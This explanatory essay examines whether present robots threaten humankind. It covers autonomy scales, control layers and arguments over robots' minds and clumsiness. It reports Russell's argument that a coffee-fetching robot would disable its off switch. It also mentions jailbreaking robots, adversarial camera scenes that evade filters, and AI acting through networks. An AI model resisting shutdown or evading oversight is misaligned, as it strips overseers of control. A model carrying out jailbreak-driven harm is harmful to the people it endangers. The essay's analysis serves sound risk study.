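# Do robots pose a threat to humankind today? The limits of robot autonomy and what they imply

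## What robots are, what autonomy means and what counts as a threat to humankind

A robot is a programmable machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with some degree of autonomy. Examples include factory arms, robot vacuums, self-driving taxis, drones and humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, arms and usually legs). The fear that such machines might turn on people is as old as the word "robot". The word comes from a Czech term for forced labour, and Karel Čapek introduced it in 1920 in his play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What "Safe Robot" Means*). Many people today, including some roboticists, argue that present robots pose no threat to humankind because technical limits keep them from thinking freely. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on how its terms are defined, since engineers and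 the public mean different things by "autonomous", and "threat" can refer to a robot crushing one worker or to human extinction.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that motors or other powered parts move it. Because a robot must have some autonomy, ISO classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. This distinction is hard to maintain. A draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the same definition of a robot but defines teleoperation as a person's real-time control of a robot's motion from a remote site, with bomb disposal and surgery among the examples. A sensible reading is that a machine able to do some tasks by itself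 remains a robot while a person steers it.

Sources also disagree about which machines count as robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), a proposal for lawmakers, excludes road vehicles, drones and anything that propels itself in water, on the grounds that regulators will treat them separately. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on Stanford courses, include a self-driving car and a camera drone among their examples. The wider definition is better for a question about danger, because an armed drone matters more here than an arm that loads dishwashers. Most robots in use are industrial machines that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars, and Rachman and colleagues call the more versatile AI-driven kind "glitchy".

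### Task autonomy and self-direction

ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Gammelli and colleagues describe it as a robot's ability to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. Neither definition requires the robot to choose its own tasks or objectives.

When engineers talk about autonomy, they usually mean task autonomy, the ability to carry out a given task without human intervention. This differs from self-direction, the ability to choose or change one's own goals, which is what people usually mean by "thinking freely".

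A robot vacuum can work without an operator, but it cannot choose its own goals. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, use the Roomba as their example of a machine that cleans an assigned area without an operator. It works out its own path round the chair legs, but it cannot conclude that the floor is clean enough for this week or that the plants need water more than the carpet needs cleaning. The philosopher Wheeler treats the self-governance of machines as control over oneself "or some relevant aspect of one's activity". This fits the vacuum, which controls its route but not its purpose.

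Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers on human-robot interaction and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy. In 178 of those, autonomy meant that no operator was involved. Only three used what they call intentional autonomy, the degree to which a robot works towards a goal that it represents internally. Even intentional autonomy is weaker than self-direction. A robot that chooses its moves to improve its chance of winning a game has a high degree of intentional autonomy, even though someone else decided that it should play. The papers hardly mention free will, and Kim and colleagues remark that few would argue robots are sophisticated enough to have it.

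*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 paper by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, disputes common misconceptions about autonomous machines. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's list of the seven myths, the first is that autonomy has a single dimension. Self-sufficiency and self-directedness are two separate dimensions.

Intelligence is also separate from agency, so "thinking freely" should not be read as "thinking well". A chess program beats every human player but has no aim beyond the game that its programmers set. Hossaini argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that a digital system might also acquire the kind of agency that living things have, maintaining itself for its own sake, without being especially intelligent.

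### A scale from teleoperation to unsupervised work

Several scales rank robots by how much they do alone. One of the clearest, by Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell, ranks farm robots by how long they run before a person has to step in. The table combines the account in No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* with slides by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, which add a level 0.

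| Level | What the robot does alone | What the person does | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond obeying commands | Steers it throughout (teleoperation) | None |
| 1 | Simple reactions, such as keeping to the middle of a crop row | Follows it within sight, hands off | About 5 minutes |
| 2 | Follows a set path and avoids most obstacles | Stays nearby and frees it when it gets stuck | About 1 hour |
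| 3 | Copes with many unusual situations | Oversees several robots, swaps batteries, makes repairs | Up to 8 hours |
| 4 | Returns to base, gets a new battery, makes minor repairs | Stays off site and sometimes helps remotely | Up to 3 days |
| 5 | Learns from its own experience and from other robots | Steps in rarely | More than 3 days |

Even a level 5 robot is not self-directed. It improves at farming beyond what its designers programmed, but people gave it that job.

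The scale was made for fields, so other machines fit it only roughly. A factory arm that welds inside a cage can repeat its program for a whole shift without help, which puts it around level 3 if judged only by how long it runs unaided. A robot vacuum is at level 2 or 3 because nobody watches it, but somebody occasionally has to pull it out from under a cabinet. A robotaxi with no one at the wheel reaches level 3 if one remote worker can look after several cars. (The car industry uses a different scale, which *SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (Smith, 2014) lists from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation. A car that drives itself only within a set area is at level 4 there, "high automation", so the two scales' numbers are not equivalent.) A humanoid is at level 0 while a person moves its arms by remote control. When an AI model controls it, it reaches level 1 or perhaps 2,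 since Google DeepMind (2026) describes its current planning model as handling multi-step tasks of several minutes.

The Foundation for American Innovation instead ranks robots by who plans their actions. In a non-autonomous system, a person determines every motion, in a program or by remote command. In a low-autonomy system, people fix the possible sequences of actions, and the software adapts the movements to sensor data. A high-autonomy system generates the sequence itself. For example, when told to load the dishwasher, it works out which items to pick up and where in the rack to put them.

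That ranking nearly reverses the order of the same machines. The caged arm drops to the bottom because engineers programmed its motions in advance and arranged the workspace so that nothing unexpected would happen. Gammelli and colleagues class this sort of robotic welding as automation and reserve "autonomy" for machines that have to make decisions in less orderly places. The AI-driven humanoid, which needs the most supervision, goes to the top. The robot that runs longest by itself therefore decides least. Neither ranking measures self-direction, and calling a robot "highly autonomous" tells the reader little unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

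### From an instruction to a movement

The newest robots run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, like the ones behind chatbots. These robots typically have several layers of control, each of which helps carry out a simple instruction such as "put the watering can on the bottom shelf".

Google DeepMind demonstrated nearly this errand in July 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 can follow an instruction to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf: it picks up the can, walks to the shelves and places it in the bin. For such a short errand, one model may be enough to turn the instruction into movement. Longer jobs, such as two robots tidying a garage together, also need a separate planner. The discussion below assumes that the robot uses every layer.

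The sentence goes first to the planning model, which Google calls an embodied reasoning model. It receives the words and the camera images and breaks the errand into steps: find the can, pick it up, walk to the shelves, set it down, check that it is there. This layer is the easiest for a person to interrupt because the owner can use ordinary words, such as "top shelf instead", or call off the errand between steps. Some delay in planning is also acceptable, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation thinks it could run on distant servers instead of inside the robot.

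Each step then goes to the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motor commands. Told to "pick up the can", the robot reaches, bends at the waist and closes its fingers. On Apollo 2 the model controls the whole body, including a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (separate ways of moving). If the maker has provided for teleoperation, a person can take over the controls at this layer. ISO's draft also describes a mixed mode, in which the program and the person steer at the same time. Either can override the other; the program may do so to avoid a collision, for instance.

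Below that is a fast controller for balance and joints. A two-legged machine is unstable and has to correct itself continuously, using sensors that measure tilt, acceleration and the position of each joint. Gammelli and colleagues give typical speeds for a four-rotor drone, which also has to correct itself continuously. Its three-dimensional map updates about twice a second and its path planner runs about ten times a second, while the flight controller makes some 200 corrections a second, using motion sensors that may supply readings 1,000 times a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react, and in that time such a controller makes about 40 corrections. Nobody can usefully intervene by hand at that speed, but engineers can set limits beforehand, such as the reduced speed of 250 millimetres a second for robot arms in ISO's draft.

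The last layer is a hard-wired stop, which halts the motors without going through either AI model. It can be a button or a circuit connected to a fence or sensor. ISO's draft defines a "protective stop", which stops the robot's motion for safety but keeps the program logic so that it can restart. An emergency stop normally cuts the power. Many joints contain a brake that closes when the power is cut, so an arm bolted to the floor stops in place. A humanoid stopped in mid-stride with the watering can also loses its balance control, and may well fall on the person who pressed the button.

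Some robots divide this work less clearly. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards single models that go straight from sensor readings to actions, which blurs the boundaries between perceiving, deciding and moving, although the robot still has to do all three. Disconnecting the network is not a reliable substitute for the stop, because Google DeepMind also offers a smaller action model that runs entirely on the robot.

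In this example, a person gives the top layer a goal, and the lower layers only work out how to reach it. If a robot of this design ever chose its own goal, that would most likely happen in the planning model.

### Three scales of harm

Harm to individuals means the injury or death of one person or a few, as when a robot arm crushes a technician or a robotaxi hits a cyclist. Small error rates matter because robots repeat their movements so often. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a machine making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

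Mass casualties are large numbers of deaths, whether hundreds or millions, from one event or campaign that leaves the rest of humankind still governing itself. There is no agreed minimum, and most of the examples people worry about are military.

A threat to humankind is a danger of human extinction or of lasting loss of human control. In the second case, people survive but can no longer decide what happens to them and cannot regain that power. A war that kills ten million people is a different kind of catastrophe because the species recovers from it. A weapon that could kill that many people is therefore not a threat to humankind for that reason alone.

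People easily confuse these scales. Armin Krishnan, a scholar of security studies writing for E-International Relations, distinguishes them. He is less afraid that military robots will become self-aware and wipe out humanity than that criminal governments will use them against their own civilians. The first would be a threat to humankind, while the second, however large the massacre, would count as mass casualties unless it spread to everyone or left people permanently unable to regain control.

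### The claim in premises

With the terms fixed, the argument from engineering comes out like this:

1. Robots cannot think freely.
2. Only a machine that thinks freely could threaten humankind.
3. So robots pose no threat to humankind at present.

Premise 1, that no present robot has self-direction, is empirical. Testing it means observing what robots do, and what the models that direct them do when nobody has given them a goal. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a similar claim in her slides *Limits of Autonomy* (2026), where she shows a foundation model together with its guardrails and its memory of the user, and labels the arrangement "by no means autonomous".

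Premise 2 is conceptual. It concerns what a threat to humankind requires, and no measurement of a robot's abilities can settle that. Somebody who wants to reject it has to describe a coherent route to extinction, or to lasting loss of control, along which no machine ever chooses its own goals. (Whether such a route is open today is then a question of fact.)

The conclusion follows from the two premises if "thinks freely" means the same in both, but the phrase often changes meaning between them. A person may defend premise 1 by pointing to humanoids that drop things and fall over, which is evidence about task autonomy, and then defend premise 2 by talking about machines that form their own intentions, which is self-direction. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because a robot could in principle have or lack goals of its own regardless of how skilled it is.

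The conclusion also applies only to the present. Premise 2 does not depend on the date, but premise 1 does, so the argument could be sound this year and fail later just because premise 1 had stopped being true. The argument also covers only the largest of the three scales of harm, so even if it is sound, a welding arm can still be dangerous to anyone who enters its cage.

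## The case that robots pose no threat because they cannot think for themselves

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, has defended this view for more than a decade. In 2014, when several well-known people in technology, though not in AI, were warning of malevolent machines, he responded in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) with "relax. Chill." He wrote that they had misunderstood "how far we really are from having volitional or intentional artificially intelligent beings", meaning machines with a will and purposes of their own. Wei (2014), in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, quotes Brooks as calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, quotes Littman,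 a computer scientist at Brown University, as calling a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction".

People who hold this view tend to argue both that robots have no minds of their own, and so cannot want to hurt anybody, and that they are too clumsy and unreliable to matter. Aylett and Vargas make both arguments in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*. They say that real robots lose their balance, fall downstairs and run out of battery after an hour or two, and that machines can model emotions but cannot feel them. Either argument could fail without the other, since a robot could be skilled but want nothing, or want to hurt someone but be too clumsy to do it.

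### The argument from mind

Brooks thinks people draw the wrong lesson from real progress. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, lets a machine recognise a cat in a picture or predict from a rising temperature that a jet engine part is about to fail. Neither skill brings the machine any closer to wanting anything. As Motherboard describes it, the robot he is arguing against would have to understand what humans are and want to destroy them. The Robot Report quotes him as saying that "None of our AI systems have any intentionality" and that they are all "very narrow tools".

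The remark about narrow tools fairly described a program that labelled cats, but it no longer fits the foundation models that direct the newest robots, which can write, translate, program and plan. Having a wide range of abilities does not give a robot a will, though, and Brooks has not changed his view on that point. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expected in mid-2026 that no robot before 2050 would have "any real idea about its own existence", or understand humans as a six-year-old does. He thinks a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog could appear in 2048 at the earliest.

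In *Partners of Humans* (2017), Igor Aleksander, a British engineer known for his work on machine consciousness, gives a more philosophical version of the argument. He divides tasks into two categories. Machines perform "algorithmic" tasks, and he thinks this would still be true if they had cognition and an artificial form of consciousness. Only truly cognitive and conscious human beings can perform "life-need" tasks. He argues that predictions that robots will seriously threaten humanity rest on a category error, the mistake of treating something as a kind of thing it is not.

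The idea of a category error comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle imagined a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks to see the university, as though it were another building. On Aleksander's view, someone who sees robots improve at chess and welding and expects them to start wanting territory makes the same sort of mistake. Presumably he thinks that hunger, rivalry and the fear of death come from having a life to sustain, and that robots cannot acquire one by getting better at algorithmic tasks.

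If Aleksander is right, better hardware will never make robots dangerous in this way. Building a conscious robot would not by itself refute him, since he already allows for a kind of machine consciousness. But his argument depends on the boundary between the two categories being permanent, and Hossaini's suggestion that digital systems might come to maintain themselves puts that in doubt. A machine that sought out electricity to go on existing, and not because a program sent it back to its dock, would have something very like a need, and "life-need" would then be a property that machines can acquire.

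If the boundary does hold, the argument rules out malice, because a machine with no needs has nothing to resent or covet, but it doesn't rule out harm. Finding a person in a camera image and steering towards them are algorithmic tasks in the ordinary sense, and a machine that does them while carrying explosives can kill without needing anything. Aleksander's charge applies to people who expect robots to rebel out of ambition, as in Čapek's play, but not to those who expect a robot to carry out a bad instruction, or a good one badly, because that prediction attributes no needs to the robot.

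The argument has more force against a lasting loss of human control. For that to happen, machines would probably have to keep operating against people's wishes, and a machine without needs lacks the most obvious reason to do so. (It isn't the only possible reason. A machine might have to stay switched on simply to finish a job.)

### Fear of robots as fear of people

A related argument traces the fear of robots to human psychology. In *Will robots take over the world?* (Rees, Richardson and Wolpert, 2013), a University of Cambridge Q&A, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson says this fear has "much more to say about human fear of each other" than about anything technical in the machines. She argues that people personify nearly everything, seeing faces in clouds and an autonomous threat in robots. Robots invite this more than clouds do because their makers are copying human beings and put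 some of their own psychology into the machines. She adds that no robot has risen up. INSEAD Knowledge makes this last point more crudely, saying that people have used AI for a long time and "the bogeyman hasn't yet come to get us".

This is a plausible account of where the fear comes from. Čapek's robots are workers, and they do what factory owners have always feared workers would do. But explaining a fear doesn't show that it is mistaken. Someone who fears dogs because one bit him as a child may still live next door to a dangerous dog. The absence of uprisings is real evidence about the machines built so far, but much weaker evidence about machines with abilities those lacked.

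Richardson's argument is also less reassuring than it seems. If people really fear each other rather than robots, they have some reason to, and people build, own and aim the robots. Gill Pratt, then a program manager at the US military research agency DARPA, came close to making this point. According to The Robot Report, he dismissed the notion of killer robots and said people should be more afraid of smartphones and of those who can get into them.

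### The argument from clumsiness

The argument that robots are too clumsy to be a threat does not depend on any theory of consciousness. The cartoonist Randall Munroe turned it into a comic essay about a robot apocalypse in which the robots fare badly. The most detailed serious version is Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which focuses on hands.

The commercial case for humanoids is that they could do human jobs without changes to the workplace, but for that they need hands about as good as a person's. Engineers have been working on this since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed a sort of Olympics for humanoids, with fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old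 can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hand.

Humanoid companies hope to get round the problem with end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns from many examples how to turn input into output. This has worked very well for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that in all of these cases people had already done a lot of work on the input. Before a speech system learns from sound, engineers usually cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks have a built-in structure that goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text in ready-made fragments, and writing is itself a technology for storing language. Nothing comparable exists for touch. Nobody can record the feel of a button going through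 a buttonhole and play it back in another country, as anyone can with a voice.

Brooks then argues that hands need that information. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 pressure receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

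The companies that Brooks criticises are not collecting this kind of data. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do chores such as folding T-shirts, and Figure, another humanoid robot company, is training its robots on first-person video of people at home. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. When a person teleoperates the robot instead, the operator feels almost nothing. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels and may explain why robots in promotional videos fold so much laundry.

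Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Their training produces a policy, a rule for choosing motor commands based on current sensor readings. People, by contrast, seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, turns all this into a forecast: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." This is less sweeping than it sounds, since he also says that robot hands may improve markedly in the meantime. He is confident, at least for the next ten years, that the companies have the wrong data and the wrong target, and less sure of his further suspicion that learning is the wrong method altogether. He isn't a neutral party, either. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about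 to take over. (The people promising humanoids within two years have rather more money at stake.)

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees similar limits in humanoids. In the 2026 Nautilus interview *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, he says that they can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but "still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables". Companies are building them, but he thinks hardly anyone is using them for useful work. He expects it will be a while before one can safely help a disabled person with physical therapy, and a very long time before robots replace carpenters, plumbers or electricians. The one job he suggests for a humanoid is night watchman, which is mostly walking around.

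Nautilus also reports that, in a vote at a robotics conference in China, about 80% of some 3,000 attendees rejected the claim that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and that this rose to 90% after a debate. The attendees were not asked whether robots were dangerous. Goldberg attributes the increase to another speaker's point that US unemployment has stayed roughly constant through a century of inventions, which has nothing to do with what robots can do.

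### Substitutes for touch

One reply to Brooks is that a robot need not feel things as people do. Many self-driving cars measure distance with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, a sense that human drivers lack. Deccan Herald, in a profile of Brooks, reports that Chinese robot vacuums with laser sensors eventually supplanted his own invention, the Roomba, which relied on cameras. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay argued more generally that a person who learned a task by touch will struggle without it, but an algorithm could learn the same task from quite different inputs, such as infrared, ultrasound or accelerometers. The reader had once built a model that estimated wrist and arm movements from computer mouse data alone.

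Brooks says he is not arguing against any of those solutions, only against the idea that ordinary colour cameras will be enough. This is a large concession, because much of his argument would not apply to a company that added the right sensors.

Finding the right sensors may still be hard, and the comparison with cars is only partly helpful. Lidar works because it measures the distance to a surface, which a driver's eyes only estimate. A substitute for touch would likewise have to detect contact, pressure and slipping, often where the hand blocks a camera's view. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and picking out the right object by feel. He also doubts that sensors in the motors would be enough, and thinks that some have to be in the robot's skin.

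Other readers questioned how much touch matters. One, a manipulation researcher who otherwise agrees with Brooks, was struck that the woman with the numb fingers, who had relied on touch all her life, needed only about twenty seconds to find another way of lighting a match. His own group's robot hands handle objects with no sensing, because their soft materials give way in useful directions. Another reader pointed out that language models mastered words without any experience of the things they refer to, after sceptics had argued, much as they now do about touch, that no machine could. But, as the same reader conceded, language models had the whole internet to learn from, and no comparable store of data exists for hand movements.

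Academic groups have started to collect better data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand attached to it. When a person uses the robot hand to handle things, its touch sensors record what happens. So for now, Brooks's complaint about missing data applies more to the companies he names than to robotics as a whole.

A more important objection for the question of danger is that robots could be harmful without human-level dexterity. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Brooks's profiler that general-purpose robots could be valuable without it. Brooks's argument is about which jobs robots can take over, and a weapon such as a cruise missile doesn't need dexterity to do harm.

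Clumsiness does bear on whether machines could manage without people. In his January scorecard, Brooks notes that humanoids cannot recharge themselves or get up after a fall without help. Even the robotaxi company Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to deal with minor problems, such as a door that a passenger has left open. Robots this dependent on people could not run a world without them, which seems a good reason to doubt a permanent robot takeover today. Their dependence is a weaker safeguard against human extinction, because it restrains a machine only if the machine takes its own survival into account, and according to the argument from mind, robots don't care whether they survive.

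### What its holders concede

Nobody quoted here claims that robots are harmless. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid in case it falls on them. He also approvingly quotes Alan Turing's 1948 warning that if a learning machine roamed the countryside, "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Littman grants that AI, like every other technology, has risks. Aylett and Vargas, who go furthest, regard cruise missiles as robots in effect, worry about drones that decide for themselves who is a terrorist, and call automated lethal weapons "a definite threat".

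Richardson's fellow interviewees at Cambridge made concessions about the future as well. The engineer Daniel Wolpert expected some misuse of robots in the near term and compared it to computer viruses, where "the real intelligence is the malicious designer". He also thought it reasonable to worry about a time when robots design better robots. The astronomer Martin Rees feared that computer networks might one day act like a single mind with goals contrary to human welfare.

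Together, these writers accept that robots can harm individuals, and those who mention weapons have little reason to rule out mass casualties. They can therefore claim only that robots do not currently threaten humankind as a whole.

Some of these arguments depend on the qualifier "at present" more than others. Aleksander's does not depend on it, because a category error remains an error whatever the date. Brooks's does, although he expects no change for centuries where minds are concerned. In the World Economic Forum's *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world*, roboticists are more cautious and expect robots to remain clearly recognisable as machines "at least over the next two decades". The argument from clumsiness depends entirely on the date, since engineers are trying to make robots less clumsy.

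Some of these limits no longer hold. Aylett and Vargas wrote that speech systems "run out of steam" beyond question and answer. Morning Star, reviewing a book on robotics, quotes its authors as saying that robots' language abilities would stay limited "for the foreseeable future". Chatbots have since made both statements obsolete, and Brooks admits that nobody expected them to be so fluent. His forecasts about robots' bodies have been more accurate. By his account, as of mid-2026 no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any ordinary, cluttered home.

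Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives a reason to expect robots' physical limits to disappear slowly. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, software then typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and hardware takes longer still. These delays are reassuring about humanoids that don't yet work, but not about missiles and drones already in service. Brooks also points out that another copy of a program costs nothing if the machines to run it already exist, so a robot now in use could get a new planning model, faults included, long before it gets better hands.

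## The cases against: harm without thought, and AI that acts without robots

Some critics of this argument say that a machine can do great harm without thinking, so a robot's lack of a mind does little to show that it is safe. Others say that the dangerous machines will be AI systems with no body, so what robots can do hardly matters. Neither reply assumes that robots think. People often treat the two as one, but they have different premises and different weak points.

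### Harm without thought

The land mine is the oldest lethal weapon that triggers itself. Synergia Foundation's *Autonomous Robots* dates it to the 1600s at the latest, and naval mines to the 1700s. A land mine goes off when anything heavy enough presses on it, whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow, and makes no choice between them. Its lack of intentions is not a good reason to leave it in the ground, and many countries have banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty.

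As an argument, the reply looks like this:

1. A machine can kill people without choosing its own goals.
2. How dangerous a machine is depends on how much force it can apply, whom it can reach and how reliably someone can stop it.
3. A machine can be dangerous in all of these ways without choosing its own goals.
4. So a robot's inability to think freely does not show that it is safe.

A mine is not a robot, since it cannot move, but the same reasoning applies to machines that can. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a driverless car, which hurts the person it hits just as much whether or not it has subjective experience. A heat-seeking missile has a goal only in the narrow sense that its behaviour is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit something, but it still endangers the pilot it is following.

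Premise 2 allows comparisons that don't involve minds. A mine has enough force to kill, but reaches only the people who tread on it. Its worst feature is that nobody can call it back, so it may still be armed long after the war. A welding arm could also kill, but only somebody inside its cage, and it has a stop button. A humanoid in a kitchen can reach everyone in the room and is harder to stop safely.

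The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), uses a similar list for technologies in general. He names power, autonomy and accessibility (how many people could use the technology). Accessibility is a useful addition because very few people can get hold of a nuclear weapon, whereas anybody can download software. A cheap robot of modest power might therefore do more harm in total than a far more powerful one kept under guard.

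In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, disputes the common assumption that people could stop a robot, particularly one that has no desires of its own. He thinks the Hollywood idea of machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil is "just silly". But he argues that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, even without a fear of death or any other aim, because it cannot fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off.

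Brooks has objected that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it would also understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answers that the program might understand perfectly well. If the people who set its goal left out something they valued, the program has no reason to treat damage to that thing as a problem. He compares it to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

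Russell's argument is stronger here, because knowing that people object to something is different from minding it. But his coffee robot has to work out that somebody might switch it off and what it could do about that, which a robot vacuum doesn't do. So this danger depends on how well the planning model reasons. Russell also thinks engineers can deal with it by making the robot uncertain about what people want. Such a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person reaching for the switch would be a sign that the robot was about to do something wrong.

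### Error, misuse and delegated force

If robots have no goals of their own, any harm they do is either unintended or intended by a person. Sam Charrington, a podcast host, similarly wrote in VentureBeat in 2018 that a robot might kill because it had decided to, because an instruction had a result nobody foresaw, or because somebody wanted it to. He thought it was premature to worry about robots that decide for themselves and that the most likely danger in the near term was people deliberately using robots to kill.

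Intended harm can be divided further by what the robot was for, which gives three ways a robot without self-direction can hurt people. The first is error, where nobody meant any harm. The second is misuse, where a person turns a robot to a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend, perhaps by hijacking it or by using a jailbreak, an input that leads an AI model to do what it was trained to refuse. The third is delegated force, where an army, a police force or an armed group acquires a robot in order to use force and leaves part of the decision about whom to attack to the machine.

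The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of harm can fail against another or make it worse. Better engineering reduces errors but also makes weapons more reliable, and security that keeps hijackers out does not stop an owner from ordering the robot to do harm.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, offer a wider taxonomy. Embodied AI means AI systems that learn and act in the physical world (a term they admit is partly marketing). They sort its risks into four groups:

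- physical risks, which they divide into purposeful and accidental harm
- informational risks, such as surveillance and misinformation
- economic risks, such as lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power
- social risks, which range from discrimination and unclear liability to unhealthy attachments to robots

Accidental harm by robots corresponds to error, which can come from a broken part, a badly specified goal, or a failure to understand ordinary things. A humanoid might put a full glass of milk on a sloping table, or a group of robots stuck in a jam might run people over while trying to free themselves. Many robots also learn partly in simulation, and what worked there may fail in a real room, a problem engineers call the reality gap.

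Their category of purposeful harm includes misuse. Someone might jailbreak a commercial four-legged robot and have it set off explosives, or make a car's driving assistant hit people. An attacker could also arrange a scene in front of a robot's camera that its vision-language-action model turns into a dangerous movement. A filter that checks only words or only images would let the scene through.

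Perlo and colleagues deal mainly with civilian robots, so they give delegated force no heading of its own, though they mention lethal drones under purposeful harm. They place the danger closest to a threat to humankind among the economic and social risks. Robots could concentrate power in their owners' hands, perhaps even help with a coup, and they could supply the violence and surveillance behind an authoritarian government.

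Perlo and colleagues expect employers to become less responsive to workers as they come to need fewer of them, and the same would presumably be true of rulers and soldiers. Dictators have always had to worry that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of machines would remove that worry, even if the machines had no goals of their own. It is debatable whether this counts as a lasting loss of human control, since a few people would still be in charge. But if the regime were worldwide and permanent, everyone else might find it hard to tell the difference between rule by those few and a loss of human control.

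### Hazards and threats

Defenders of the original argument can accept most of this. They can say that robots are hazardous in the way cars are, and that nobody calls cars a threat to humankind. Charrington himself told his readers that their chance of dying at the hands of an autonomous killer robot was "really, really, really small".

The comparison with cars shows how a hazard differs from a threat to humankind. One car crash doesn't set off others around the world, and between crashes people can fix the road, recall the model or take away a licence. To threaten humankind, a harm would have to reach nearly everyone before anybody could stop it, or leave the survivors unable to recover.

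Robots differ from ordinary cars in some ways that matter. Cars are comparatively easy to regulate, as Perlo and colleagues point out, because they usually stay on roads, while future robots will go into homes, shops and schools. That makes them a more awkward hazard but still only a hazard. A bigger difference is that many robots can run the same software, so that one faulty or malicious update could affect all of them at once. (This is increasingly true of cars as well.)

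Armed robots make the comparison look weaker still. In Aventine's interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell describes a drone two or three inches across with a small explosive charge, enough to kill one person. A truck could carry a million of them. He considers such drones a weapon of mass destruction that would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because making them doesn't require a huge military industry. The number of people an attacker could kill would no longer depend on how many gunmen he could recruit. But Russell's example concerns mass casualties rather than a threat to humankind.

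Something can threaten humankind without thinking, however. Bengio notes that a virus, which he calls the "least intelligent entity", could destroy humanity. A single virus particle has almost no force, but the infection can reach everyone, and nobody can switch it off because it copies itself. A virus isn't a machine, but a machine could have the same lack of judgement. For example, a nuclear arsenal wired to launch itself whenever a sensor trips would make no more of a choice than a land mine does.

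So a machine could threaten humankind without thinking freely, and the original argument fails as a proof. Its conclusion may still be correct. Today's robots do not copy themselves, they run out of battery, and most carry no weapons. Whether they could still threaten humankind depends on how many there are, what they could do to people and how quickly people could stop them.

### AI that acts through networks, money and people

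Other critics think robots are the wrong place to look. Their argument has these premises:

1. An AI system can affect the physical world through computer networks, money and people who follow its instructions.
2. A capable enough AI system with a harmful goal could use these means to threaten humankind.
3. The limits of robots do not restrict any of these means.
4. So the limits of robots protect nobody from such a system.

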